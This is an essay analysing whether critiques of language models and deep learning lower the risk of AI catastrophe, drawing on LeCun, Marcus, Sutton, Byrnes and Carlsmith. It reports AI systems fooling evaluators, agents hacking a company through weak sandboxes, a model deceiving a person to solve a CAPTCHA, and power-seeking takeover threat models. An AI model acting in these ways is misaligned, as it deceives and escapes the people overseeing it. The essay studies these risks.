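# What doubts about language models and deep learning imply for the risk of AI catastrophe

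## The inference from "language models are a dead end" to "AI is not dangerous"

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are large neural networks trained first to predict text and then with feedback and rewards. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they have been central to a public argument about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of most or all people, or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People who fear such a catastrophe mostly expect it from systems more capable than today's. They have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all the intellectual work people can, including long projects without human help, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities.

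Many researchers and commentators doubt that language models will ever become AGI, and some of them conclude that an AI catastrophe is unlikely. That conclusion also covers any technology that might come after language models, so it depends on assumptions about what will replace them, when, and how dangerous the replacement will be.

The argument reached a wide audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed and personally estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) quoted both in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* and told readers not to worry about that scenario. The computer scientist Cal Newport responded in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale.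 But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that scaling up language models would fall far short of producing superintelligence, and that the near future holds "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

### How the systems work and how they go wrong

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, loosely inspired by neurons, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights determine what the network does. Developers choose the training data and the measure of error, but they don't set the weights by hand. During training, a computer runs the network on an example, measures how wrong the output is (the loss, L), and works out whether a small increase in each weight w would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, so that w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size.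 This procedure is called gradient descent, and deep learning is its use on networks with many layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image network whose early layers learn to detect edges and whose deeper layers learn to pick out faces, without a programmer specifying either.

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, using gradient descent to raise the probability it gives to the word that actually came next. Since people wrote most of that text, pretraining is largely learning by imitation. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behavior earns a numerical reward. Sometimes the reward reflects human ratings of the model's answers. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check that the answer is right or that the code passes its tests, and the model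 can then settle on methods that no person demonstrated. Finally, developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser and a memory, with software that lets it plan and act over many steps. The result is an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal, usually one a user has typed in, with little supervision.

An AI system is misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. First, the goal people specify may be a poor stand-in for the goal they had in mind. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. Second, the system may draw the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent, a game-playing network with no language model in it,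 to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and the problem is still unsolved. The worry about catastrophe is that a system much more capable than people could pursue a mistaken goal like these and nobody would be able to stop it.

### The inference step by step

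Scott Alexander's essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives the inference in the form in which people usually meet it: language models can never be AGI, AGI needs a "new paradigm", and therefore AGI is too far off to be worth worrying about. Written out in full, it runs:

1. Language models will not become AGI.
2. Nothing else will become AGI soon.
3. What comes later will be no more dangerous than the systems of today.
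4. So the risk of catastrophe is low.

Most of the public argument is about step 1. Steps 2 and 3 often go unstated, and the conclusion needs both.

The economics writer Noah Smith made an early version of this inference in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023). He listed ways humanity could die out quickly, including nuclear war, engineered diseases and extermination by robots, and found no plausible way for a program that only produces text on request to cause any of them. He granted that AGI might exist one day and might kill everyone. Read strictly, his argument therefore covers only language models, but he offered much broader comfort to readers worried about being wiped out by a superior intelligence.

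On step 2, Newport thinks superintelligence may be impossible and, if it is possible, is many key innovations away. This claim has the right scope because it covers all of AI, but we can't infer a date from it, since some fields produce several key innovations in a decade. Newport also correctly points out that AI includes more than language models, and that the systems that win at games, predict protein structures and drive cars have very little to do with them. This weakens the inference, because if so much progress came from elsewhere, AI could keep advancing even if language models stopped improving.

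Alexander grants step 1 for the sake of argument but disputes the inference drawn from it. He estimates how long we should expect to wait for an advance as large as the transformer, the network design underlying today's language models. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years has a T/(T+t) chance of lasting at least t more. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 50% chance of a comparable advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. This forecast is crude, since it rests on the age of a single invention, and an advance as big as the transformer might still fall well short of AGI. But it is enough to show that needing a new paradigm does not by itself mean AGI is far off.

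The computer scientist Yann LeCun is the critic people most often cite for the whole inference. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, a profile from his years as chief AI scientist at Meta, he called existential fears "preposterous" and predicted that the enthusiasm for language models would soon hit a dead end. More recently, he has mostly given reasons other than the limits of language models for dismissing those fears. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about incidents such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun blamed poor human oversight and badly designed sandboxes (restricted environments meant to isolate a program from the outside world), and he considers such incidents entirely preventable.

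According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (박, 2026), LeCun said in Seoul eleven days later that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces knowledge people already have. He said robots will need a completely new kind of AI system. He added that AI will advance gradually and across many fields, so no system could suddenly appear and rule over people.

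Gradual progress and competent engineering are real arguments for step 3. If LeCun is right about them, they would also make a successor to language models safer. But these arguments don't depend on the limits of language models, and would be just as strong if language models led to AGI. Anyone who adopts LeCun's lack of worry has to adopt and defend these arguments too. By contrast, the remark that AI is not smart enough describes only current systems.

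### A true premise and a false conclusion

In an earlier essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport compared talk of controlling superintelligence to a bioethics lecture on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. In a comment on the essay, a self-described "LLM-skeptical superintelligence safety researcher" agreed with Newport that language models are not part of the path to superintelligence and that superintelligence will not arrive within five years, but strongly rejected the idea that people therefore have no reason to discuss it. The commenter argued that human brains use algorithms to do things far beyond language models, and that somebody could discover those algorithms and run them on chips at greater speed and scale.

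Suppose the commenter is right and language models stall. Fifteen years from now, a laboratory finds the missing algorithms and builds a system that outperforms people at everything, before anyone has learned how to make such a system pursue the goals its builders intend. People permanently lose control of it. In this scenario, the catastrophe happens even though step 1 is true and the critics were right about the limits of language models.

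The logical point holds even if the story is unlikely. How likely the story is depends on steps 2 and 3, which readers debated under Newport's essay. The commenter thought a 50% chance of superintelligence within twenty years was reasonable, and noted that several experts who doubt language models also find it plausible on that timescale. Another reader answered that such forecasts are mostly "vibes", that self-driving cars and fusion power both missed their predicted dates, and that the brain may be incredibly hard to reverse-engineer even if it is purely physical. This is a fair objection to confidence that superintelligence will arrive within twenty years, but it gives little support to equal confidence that it won't, which step 2 requires.

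### Risk by a date and risk over all time

Coxon wrote about the end of this decade and Hubinger about the next ten years. The title of the essay by Marcus denies that AI will kill all humans by 2030, and inside the essay he writes that machines are not yet superintelligent but presumably will be eventually. A reader could accept both the denial in that title and Hubinger's estimate without contradicting themselves, because the two cover different periods. (Marcus disputes more than dates. He also thinks nobody has explained convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would get from motive and ability to the death of every last person.)

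Risk by a fixed date is the probability that a catastrophe happens before, say, the end of 2040. When a critic persuades people that AGI will come later than they thought, their estimate of this risk falls, because some of the possible catastrophes they had counted would now happen after the cutoff. The estimate would fall even if they thought AGI was just as dangerous as before and just as certain to arrive eventually.

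Risk over all time has no cutoff, so a catastrophe that moves from 2035 to 2050 still counts in full. A delay reduces this risk only if something useful happens during the extra years, such as alignment research succeeding or governments finding a way to control the technology. A delay could also increase the risk if conditions get worse in that time.

Both quantities are useful. Somebody wondering about their own lifetime, or a ministry planning a budget, needs a date, but somebody thinking about humanity's long-run survival does not. An argument goes wrong when it switches between the two. For example, evidence that AGI is more than five years away supports a low five-year risk, but the audience concludes that "AI is not dangerous", which specifies no date.

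The version Alexander describes also jumps from "far away" to "not worth worrying about". That is a judgment about priorities, which depends on more than a probability. The commenter on Newport's essay observed that people routinely plan retirement and infrastructure twenty years ahead, and that they argue about how the climate might change by 2100.

### Total risk as a sum over paths

One line is enough to hold all of this. Total risk is the sum, over every path, of the probability of the path times its conditional risk:

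P(catastrophe) = Σ P(path) × P(catastrophe | path)

A path is one of the mutually exclusive routes by which AGI might arrive, such as language models, some other kind of deep learning, or a method outside deep learning. "No AGI by the chosen date" also counts as a path, so the probabilities of the paths add up to one. A path's conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that events follow that path.

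A critique can change the probabilities of the paths. Because they add up to one, any probability a critic takes from language models has to go to something else. The total risk probably falls if it goes to "no AGI by the chosen date", but could rise or fall if it goes to a successor, depending on how dangerous the successor is. People who make this inference usually move all of the probability to "no AGI" without saying so.

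Other critiques change the conditional risks. For example, the argument that good sandboxes can contain any agent lowers the conditional risk of paths that involve agents, but it doesn't change how likely each path is. Still others change the expected dates, which directly affects an estimate of risk by a fixed date but affects an all-time estimate only through what people do with the time.

Even without AGI, the risk of an AI catastrophe is not zero, as Smith's later writing illustrates. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, written three years after the first essay, he still thinks he was probably right about the chatbots of early 2023. But he had missed that code is also a language, so language models could learn to write software and carry out whole tasks as agents. He now worries most about a human terrorist who strips the safeguards from a capable model, has it design a hundred lethal viruses,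 and then has it hack automated laboratories to produce them. Smith does not know whether this is possible, but it does not obviously require AGI, so being right that AGI is distant does not by itself answer the worry.

Each of these changes needs its own evidence, because a single critique can push them in opposite directions. Suppose language models stall, and ten years later a method that relies much less on human text replaces them. AGI would then arrive later, which lowers the risk by 2040, but the conditional risk may be higher on the new path than on the old one. Proof that language models cannot reach AGI would reduce the probability of only that one path to zero. Where that probability can go instead depends on how wide a class of systems the critic's argument covers.

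## Identify which technology the critique targets

People who say "Language models will never be AGI" may mean programs that predict text, the agents that companies sell today, or neural networks in general. These three claims rule out very different amounts of future technology. The level of a critique is the widest class of AI systems that its argument covers.

### Four nested classes

Each class in this table contains all the classes above it.

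| Class | What it includes | What a sound argument against the whole class leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text predictors | Networks trained only to predict the next word of written text | Language models with other data, training or tools |
| Language models | Text predictors, and the systems developers now build from them with images, tools and reinforcement learning | Other deep learning, such as networks that learn mainly from video or from playing games |
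| Deep learning | Every many-layered network trained by gradient descent | Learning by other means, such as simulated evolution or a rule closer to the brain's |
| Learning and search | Every system that gets its abilities by learning, or by searching through possible solutions | Programs whose abilities people write in by hand, or no AGI at all |

GPT-3, as OpenAI released it in 2020, was a text predictor. Claude is a language model in the wider sense. The game-playing network that went to where the coin used to be is an example of deep learning but not a language model. Few critics of language models argue against the widest class, because they would have to explain why a machine could not learn the way people do.

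A sound argument against a wide class of systems also applies to every narrower class within it. If no deep learning system can become AGI, then no language model can. But other deep learning systems might still become AGI even if language models cannot. Similarly, a proof in 1940 that propeller planes could not fly faster than sound in level flight would not have ruled out supersonic jets.

The same rule applies to probabilities. Someone who gives language models a 10% chance of being the first AGI by 2040 must give deep learning as a whole at least 10%, but could consistently give it 60%. In the sum over paths, a critique lowers the probability of only the class it covers, so an argument against language models alone could lower the 10% and leave the 60% unchanged.

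If a language model became AGI tomorrow, that would refute both the claim that language models can't become AGI and the broader claim that deep learning can't produce it. Claims about wider classes of technology are therefore easier to refute and need more support. A critic who wants to reassure people about AI in general has to defend such a broad claim.

The rule applies to whole systems, which can do things that their parts cannot. An agent that combines a text predictor with a calculator can multiply long numbers well even if the predictor alone is bad at it. An argument about a limitation of the predictor applies to the agent only if the added parts don't remove that limitation.

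### Three tests for finding the level

A critique applies to the systems that share the property its argument relies on. For example, in 2023 LeCun argued that if a model writes one word at a time and has a probability e of going wrong at each word, an answer of n words stays right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.01, that is 37% for 100 words and about 0.004% for 1,000. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never correct one. The second assumption is false for an agent that runs its code, sees a test fail and fixes the bug. The argument therefore covers systems that answer in one pass without correction, which excludes many language models but would include a robot controller that chose each movement in the same way.

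How much technology a critique covers depends on the property it cites. A critique of training on text alone applies to text predictors. A critique of frozen weights applies to the usual practice of not changing a model's weights after release, which means the model can keep what it learns on the job only as text in its working memory or notes. Most language models on sale work this way, but gradient descent doesn't require developers to stop training. A broader critique is that networks trained by gradient descent tend to overwrite old skills when they train on new material. If nobody could ever fix this, it would be a problem for all of deep learning.

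It helps to decide what system would refute the critic before anyone builds one. In October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), LeCun pointed out that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a fully self-driving car or a robot that can do a task without any training for it. Suppose a robot passes this test next year, and its controller is a language model with cameras and further training on robot movements. If LeCun would accept that he was wrong, his claim was about language models as developers now build them, but if he would answer that such a controller is no longer really a language model, his claim was much narrower than it sounded.

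**What last common ancestor does the critic expect AGI and language models to share?** This test comes from Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, which arranges the history of AI as an evolutionary tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered network) from 1967, modern deep learning from 2010, and the transformer from 2017. Chatbots trained on human ratings followed in 2022, and models that reason at length before they answer in 2024. Two current chatbots have a very recent common ancestor. A critic who says AGI needs a "new paradigm" should say where the branch to AGI splits from the branch to chatbots.

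Alexander expects a fairly late split. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning, since it is a reasonable way to reproduce the brain's learning on computers. The brain shows that a neural network can be generally intelligent, but not that other designs can't be, so the comparison supports only a guess that AGI will descend from neural networks. Hybrids are also hard to place on the tree. A system that combines a neural network with hand-built logic descends from both, so the critic has to say how much it inherits from each.

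### LeCun rejects language models and keeps deep learning

LeCun uses several arguments, and they work at different levels. The narrowest is a calculation that DoNews (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, took from a recent interview. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are roughly words, at about three bytes each. LeCun puts the total at around 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes per second, so the child has taken in

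16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

through the eyes alone. LeCun concluded that training only on text will never produce human-level AI.

This argument relies on the training data being only text, so it applies only to text predictors. Many current models also train on images, and some on audio and video. Somebody could accept every number in the argument and still expect a language model trained on enough video to reach AGI. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because it counts bytes rather than what a learner can get out of them. Each moment of vision mostly repeats the one before, and children born blind grow up intelligent without any visual data.

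His main objection goes further. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said in an April talk that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcomes of their actions. He wants AI to plan using a "world model", a system that predicts what state would follow from the current state of the world and an imagined action. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in July he granted that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but denied that they will lead to real intelligence. Because this objection is about what the systems learn to predict, it also applies to language models with tools and images, provided they really do lack such a model of the world.

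LeCun's critique doesn't apply to deep learning. As Forlini notes, LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for his work on deep learning, and he expects world models to learn from video and other sensory data. Alexander places the split between LeCun's approach and language models just before the transformer. It may come even later, since the prototypes LeCun's group published at Meta use transformers. Either way, his AGI would be closely related to language models.

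LeCun's evidence about cars and robots fits this position badly. Most of the self-driving systems that have fallen short of his standard rely on deep learning, and many contain no language model. If slow learning in the physical world counts against language models, it also counts against much of the deep learning that LeCun wants to keep. He needs a separate reason to think that world models will succeed where those networks have not. Without one, his evidence supports later dates for AGI more than it supports world models.

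### Marcus wants deep learning combined with something else

Marcus has consistently argued for keeping neural networks. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he wrote that researchers did not need to abandon deep learning but should treat it as one tool among many. He wants to combine it with symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and symbols, as algebra and ordinary computer programs do. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he calls this combination, known as neurosymbolic AI, a stronger starting point than language models alone. In *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), Axios reports him saying that language models will probably never deliver the promised revolution, but that AGI could.

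Marcus's argument targets neural networks that lack symbolic machinery. It is broader than LeCun's because it counts against any neural network working alone, including a world model trained on video. But it stops applying once developers connect the network to a symbolic system, which they have been doing for some time. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, a summary of a 2026 on-stage interview, Marcus himself says that the big AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, for instance in the programming agent Claude Code.

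So on Marcus's own account, the leading agents have already begun to move beyond the pure language models he argued against. His critique of those models could be entirely right and still be little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, because the companies he criticizes are already developing the kind of hybrid he recommends.

Marcus's reaction to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September shows how hard the boundary has become to draw. The model was tested on ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI system must work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. The test's organizers found that the model surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels and wrote itself a compact symbolic description of each game, with the current state and the effect of each control. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily" vindicating after nearly a decade of campaigning for symbolic world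 models.

Marcus is right that symbols turned out to be useful. The implications for deep learning depend on where the symbols came from. If OpenAI's engineers built in a symbolic component, Astra is a hybrid and supports Marcus's forecast that networks would need one. If the network learned to write and use symbolic descriptions in training, then gradient descent produced the ability he thought it lacked. Marcus notes that outsiders know little about how the system works, so this remains open. Either way, a system at the center of the language-model industry now does something he had long said the industry's systems couldn't do. The result is also some evidence against LeCun's complaint that agents can't predict what their actions will do, although small games are far simpler than a kitchen or a road.

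News broke on November 20, 2026 that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Two days later, in his most recent statement on the subject, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. Alpöge guided the work over several months. It also depended on Lean, a symbolic program that checks proofs, and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and nothing comparable exists in biology, business or robotics.

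This argument differs from the one about pure networks. It grants that a hybrid has done something extraordinary but doubts that the success will carry over to fields where no program can check the answer. The obstacle is now the lack of automatic checking, which is a property of the field of work rather than the network. It would hold back any system, language model or not, that improves mainly by trying things and having a program check them, but not one that could learn from rarer or messier feedback, as people do. In September Marcus named success at open-ended tasks in the real world as something that would count against him, and he has a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage about ten specific tasks. At that time he knew of no AI that had managed any of the ten.

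The critics also disagree about what should come next. Scientific American reports that LeCun, while still at Meta, called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is probably a mistake. He is known for the "bitter lesson", his observation that general methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. LeCun and Marcus share doubts only about language models on their own. LeCun objects to hybrids and Marcus to pure neural networks, but neither accepts the other's objection, and each expects his own route to work. Combining their objections would therefore wrongly suggest that experts have ruled out nearly all of deep learning.

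### Byrnes expects a different kind of machine learning

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, wrote in June 2025 that he expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI that learns more like the human brain does. He doubts language models but is very worried about what will replace them.

In Byrnes's account, a scientist who works on a problem for years keeps changing what they know, and each new idea becomes a foundation for the next. Byrnes argues that a network can't pick up this ability by imitating what people write, because it would have to copy the learning process as well as its products, and then keep that process running with weights that no longer change. His argument therefore applies to systems that learn by imitation and have frozen weights. These include text predictors, and they include language models to the extent that their abilities still come from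 imitation.

An obvious reply is that language models no longer only imitate. Reinforcement learning changes their weights in response to success and failure, and companies could let that training continue after release. Byrnes doubts that anyone can turn a language model into a real continual learner this way, but that doubt does not follow from the argument about imitation. Neither claim applies to all of machine learning, because the successor he forecasts would itself learn from experience. Whether that successor would also count as deep learning depends on how closely its learning algorithm resembles gradient descent.

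### How narrow arguments become wide conclusions

Titles and summaries cause much of the confusion about what a critique targets. Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in 2022. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he explains that the essay addressed pure pretraining scaling, the idea that developers could keep improving models just by pretraining larger ones on more data. That idea concerns one way of improving language models, but a reader who remembers only the essay's title may think he also argued against the networks that predict protein structures.

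Other people then widen a critic's claim further. The podcast page for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?* presents Marcus as believing that we need to "ditch LLMs and go back to the drawing board", which leaves out the neural half of his hybrid approach. Similarly, LeCun's sentence in DoNews is about training on text alone, but the summary above the article turns it into a claim about language models. The safest way to identify which technology a critique targets is to check what the critic's own argument assumes.

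A second error comes from the name "language model", which has stayed the same while the systems have changed. In 2022 it usually meant a text predictor with some training on human ratings. In 2026 it can mean a system that looks at images, reasons for hours, writes and runs programs, and sends its proofs to a checker. A critique from 2022 may still be right about the newer systems, but someone has to show that they still have the property it relied on. Marcus did some of this work when reasoning models appeared, by adding to the old argument about next-word prediction a separate argument that the models' written reasoning is less than it seems.

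Enthusiasts make the same mistake in the other direction. Claude, Lean, a huge library and a gifted mathematician together produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is strong evidence of what that combination can do, but it doesn't show that larger text predictors would have found it alone.

### A new paradigm may be close

Finally, it is a mistake to assume that a new paradigm is far off, and Alexander's waiting times already cast doubt on that assumption. People also use the word "paradigm" for advances of different sizes. On Alexander's tree, chatbots trained on human ratings and models that reason at length arrived two years apart, and people have called both new paradigms. The transformer was a larger step, and deep learning was larger still. If the common ancestor of AGI and language models is an early one, AGI would differ a lot from language models, but we still wouldn't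 know how long it will take to build, since researchers can work on several branches at once.

Critics' remarks about timing are less reassuring than people take them to be. The AI researcher François Chollet, who co-founded the organization behind ARC-AGI, said that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by "five to 10 years". *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revived the remark in October. That is a long delay for an investor, but it is finite, and the claim assumes that the field was making progress toward AGI.

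LeCun is more cautious. He said at Brown University that at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence, but they would not have reached it. He added that it will almost certainly be harder than people think, because in seventy years of AI it always has been. This is a real argument for later dates, and it applies to much more than language models. But it rests on the history of the whole field, so anyone who relies on it has to defend it against the recent pace of progress, and the claim that language models are a dead end doesn't help with that.

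## Separate claims about capability from claims about agency

People often argue that language models are not to be feared because they cannot reason and have no goals. The first reason is a capability claim, meaning a claim that a class of systems cannot do certain things. The second is an agency claim, meaning a claim that a class of systems does not have or pursue goals of its own. Either can be true without the other. For example, a wasp pursues goals but has very little ability, while a network that predicts protein structures does so far better than any biologist but pursues no goals.

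LeCun has made both kinds of claim. In Seoul, he said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, which is a claim about capability. He also told Fortune that OpenAI's rogue agents had done what people asked of them, which is a claim about agency because it concerns whose goals the agents were pursuing.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the argument that AI will take power from people into six premises. They concern systems with three properties:

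- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is accurate enough to include what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

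Each premise is about the period up to 2070 and assumes that the ones above it are true.

| Premise | Effect of a capability claim | Effect of an agency claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building systems with all three properties becomes possible and affordable. | Denies advanced capability, and perhaps strategic awareness | Denies agentic planning, if the claim is that the systems pursue no objectives at all |
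| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them. | Weakens it, if the systems are too unreliable to be worth using | Weakens it, if tools without goals can do the same work |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy. | None | Denies it, if the systems have no objectives that could go wrong |
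| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects (say, more than $1 trillion of damage). | Weakens it, if the systems can do little damage | Denies it, for the same reason as premise 3 |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | Weakens it, if people can still stop the systems | None, once premise 4 is true |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | None | None |

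Carlsmith gave each premise a probability and multiplied the six together. In April 2021 he arrived at about 5% by 2070, and in May 2022 he raised this to more than 10%.

If someone accepts the 5% estimate and a critic then persuades them that systems with all three properties are half as likely by 2070 as they thought, their estimate falls to 2.5%, but the probabilities they give the other five premises stay the same. If the critic instead persuades them that such systems would almost never seek power, their estimate falls close to zero and stays there however capable the systems become.

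Carlsmith's threshold for capability is lower than AGI. A system only has to outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, so "language models will never be AGI" does not by itself refute premise 1. His threshold for agency is also low. A system meets it by planning toward an objective, even if it has no feelings and didn't choose the objective itself. A critic who says "it only pursues the goals we give it" has therefore conceded agentic planning, and has to dispute premises 3 and 4 instead by showing that the goals people give a system won't lead it to seek power.

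### Capability limits expire, and misuse needs no goals

A limit on capability lowers the risk only while it lasts. In 2020, GPT-3 could not carry out a long plan, which was a good reason not to fear that it would take over. But this reason doesn't apply to an agent that works for days. Companies make money by removing such limits, so a capability claim is little use for judging the risk in 2040 unless it comes with a forecast of how long the limit will last.

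The claim that a system lacks agency, if true, would be more reassuring than the claim that it lacks capability. A system that pursues nothing has no reason to resist people or gather power, however capable it becomes. For example, a network that predicts protein structures would still do only that if it became ten times better at it.

A system without goals can still do harm when a person supplies the goal, or when it fails in an important job. Marcus made this point in 2023 in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. His near-term worry was "Mediocre AI" rather than superintelligent machines beyond human control. By Mediocre AI he meant unreliable software that huge numbers of people use and that has access to much of the world. He argued that the critical variable is often power rather than intelligence, and that power often comes down to access, giving the example of an idiot with the nuclear codes, who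 could in principle destroy the world.

Marcus's evidence was modest. A language model had tricked a person into solving a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. Europol, the EU's police agency, had warned that language models would make fraud faster and more convincing and could help terrorists gather information and spread propaganda. Marcus extrapolated from this to the possibility that terrorists could set off a nuclear war or release a pathogen worse than covid-19. He called the probability unknown but not zero.

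Fraud and propaganda fall far short of killing most people, and Marcus himself thought that humans might not literally be "wiped from the earth". But no step of his argument requires a machine with goals, so doubts about whether models have agency don't answer it. Doubts about their capability do weaken it, because a terrorist gains less from a model that is bad at biology.

### The case that language models have no goals

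Richard Sutton has stated the agency claim directly. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he called having a goal "the essence of intelligence" and endorsed computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that language models do have a goal, to predict the next word. Sutton replied that this doesn't count because it doesn't change the world, as the predictions have no influence on the words that arrive.

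He also argued that a language model has no standard for what it should say. In reinforcement learning, the reward indicates whether a choice was good, but when a language model converses, nothing in the setup makes one reply right rather than another.

Other researchers reach a similar view from the study of culture and language. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to writing, print and libraries, which give people access to what other people have thought. A library can contain books on how to seize power without having any desire to seize it. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, also treats AI as an economic and social phenomenon. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf 2026), Jordan called superintelligence a science-fiction term. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and colleagues describe chatbots as role-players. A network trained on human writing can produce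 the lines of many kinds of character, so if it writes that it is afraid of being switched off, it may only be playing a character who would say that.

Together, these views make a strong case against premises 3 and 4. Taking power from humanity would require an aim that persists across tasks for months or years. The aims in a language model's output seem to belong to whoever wrote the request or to the character the model is playing, and they change when the request changes, so on this view the model has no stable objective that could go wrong.

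The case against agency is strongest for networks that have only learned to predict text. When Patel pointed out that language models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answered that mathematics is different because it doesn't require learning about the physical world. He conceded that in mathematics the models "can have a goal to find the proof", which people had in some way given them. This concession seems to apply to programming too, and to any other work in which developers reward a model for passing an automatic check.

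The argument that a model is only playing a role has a similar weakness. An agent that plays a burglar and has real tools will still break in. If its behavior is only a role, developers may be able to change it with better instructions, but the harm it does before then is just as real.

Sutton's view is also no reason to worry less about what comes after language models. If goals are essential to intelligence, then anyone who builds a fully intelligent machine will build one with goals. Sutton is trying to build one himself. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, and he thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. Quoting Sutton to show that language models are harmless leaves out that he, like Byrnes, expects something with goals to replace them.

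### Whether one limit explains both

Thane Ruthenis, who works on AI alignment, argued in 2023 that the same thing limits both what language models can do and how dangerous they are. He started from human beings, the only known systems that can model the world in depth and steer it toward their goals. Fear of an AI catastrophe is fear of machines that can do this better than people and have different values.

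Several researchers had concluded from studies of language models that these systems were not secretly plotting and that their training would never make them plot. Ruthenis agreed, but he took this as a sign that language models were not on course to become AGI. In his account, plotting against people and founding a new science both require a system to consider many possible actions, work out their consequences and choose the one that best serves its aim. A system that can't do this is safe, but for the same reason it can't do the most valuable work. Giving it this ability would make it capable of both plotting and that work, and the leading AI companies are trying to do so.

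He was especially worried about people who are right about today's systems. A researcher might correctly conclude that language models are safe, then find a small design change that overcomes one of their limitations but also removes the property that made them safe. Because the researcher still thinks of the new system as a language model with a tweak, nobody checks whether it is still safe.

If Ruthenis is right, a critic can't use the agency claim as a second line of defense for when the capability claim fails, because the two would fail together. But his argument supports some of Carlsmith's premises much better than others. It gives a reason to expect that very capable systems will plan, which is part of premise 1. It gives much less reason to expect that their aims will be bad. One critic pointed out that people could generalize from humans in another way, since humans tend to care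 about one another and have not destroyed the world. (This critic still put the chance of a huge catastrophe at 5–15%, and expected the dangerous agency to come mostly from the software that developers build around a model.)

Another reply was that a language model may only be able to plan by writing out its reasoning in ordinary language. It runs its network once for each word it writes, and a single run may be too short for serious planning. A model limited in this way could be extremely useful, and could be an agent in Carlsmith's sense, but people could read its plans. Most stories in which an AI secretly deceives its developers would then be impossible.

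This reply gave a probability of about 15% that AI will be able to automate research and development without being able to do serious planning inside a single run. Another reader thought this much more likely. Designs that train efficiently tend to do little in one run, and written reasoning greatly extends what they can compute. Ruthenis accepted that such agents were conceivable but guessed that they would need so much computing power that a new design would reach AGI first.

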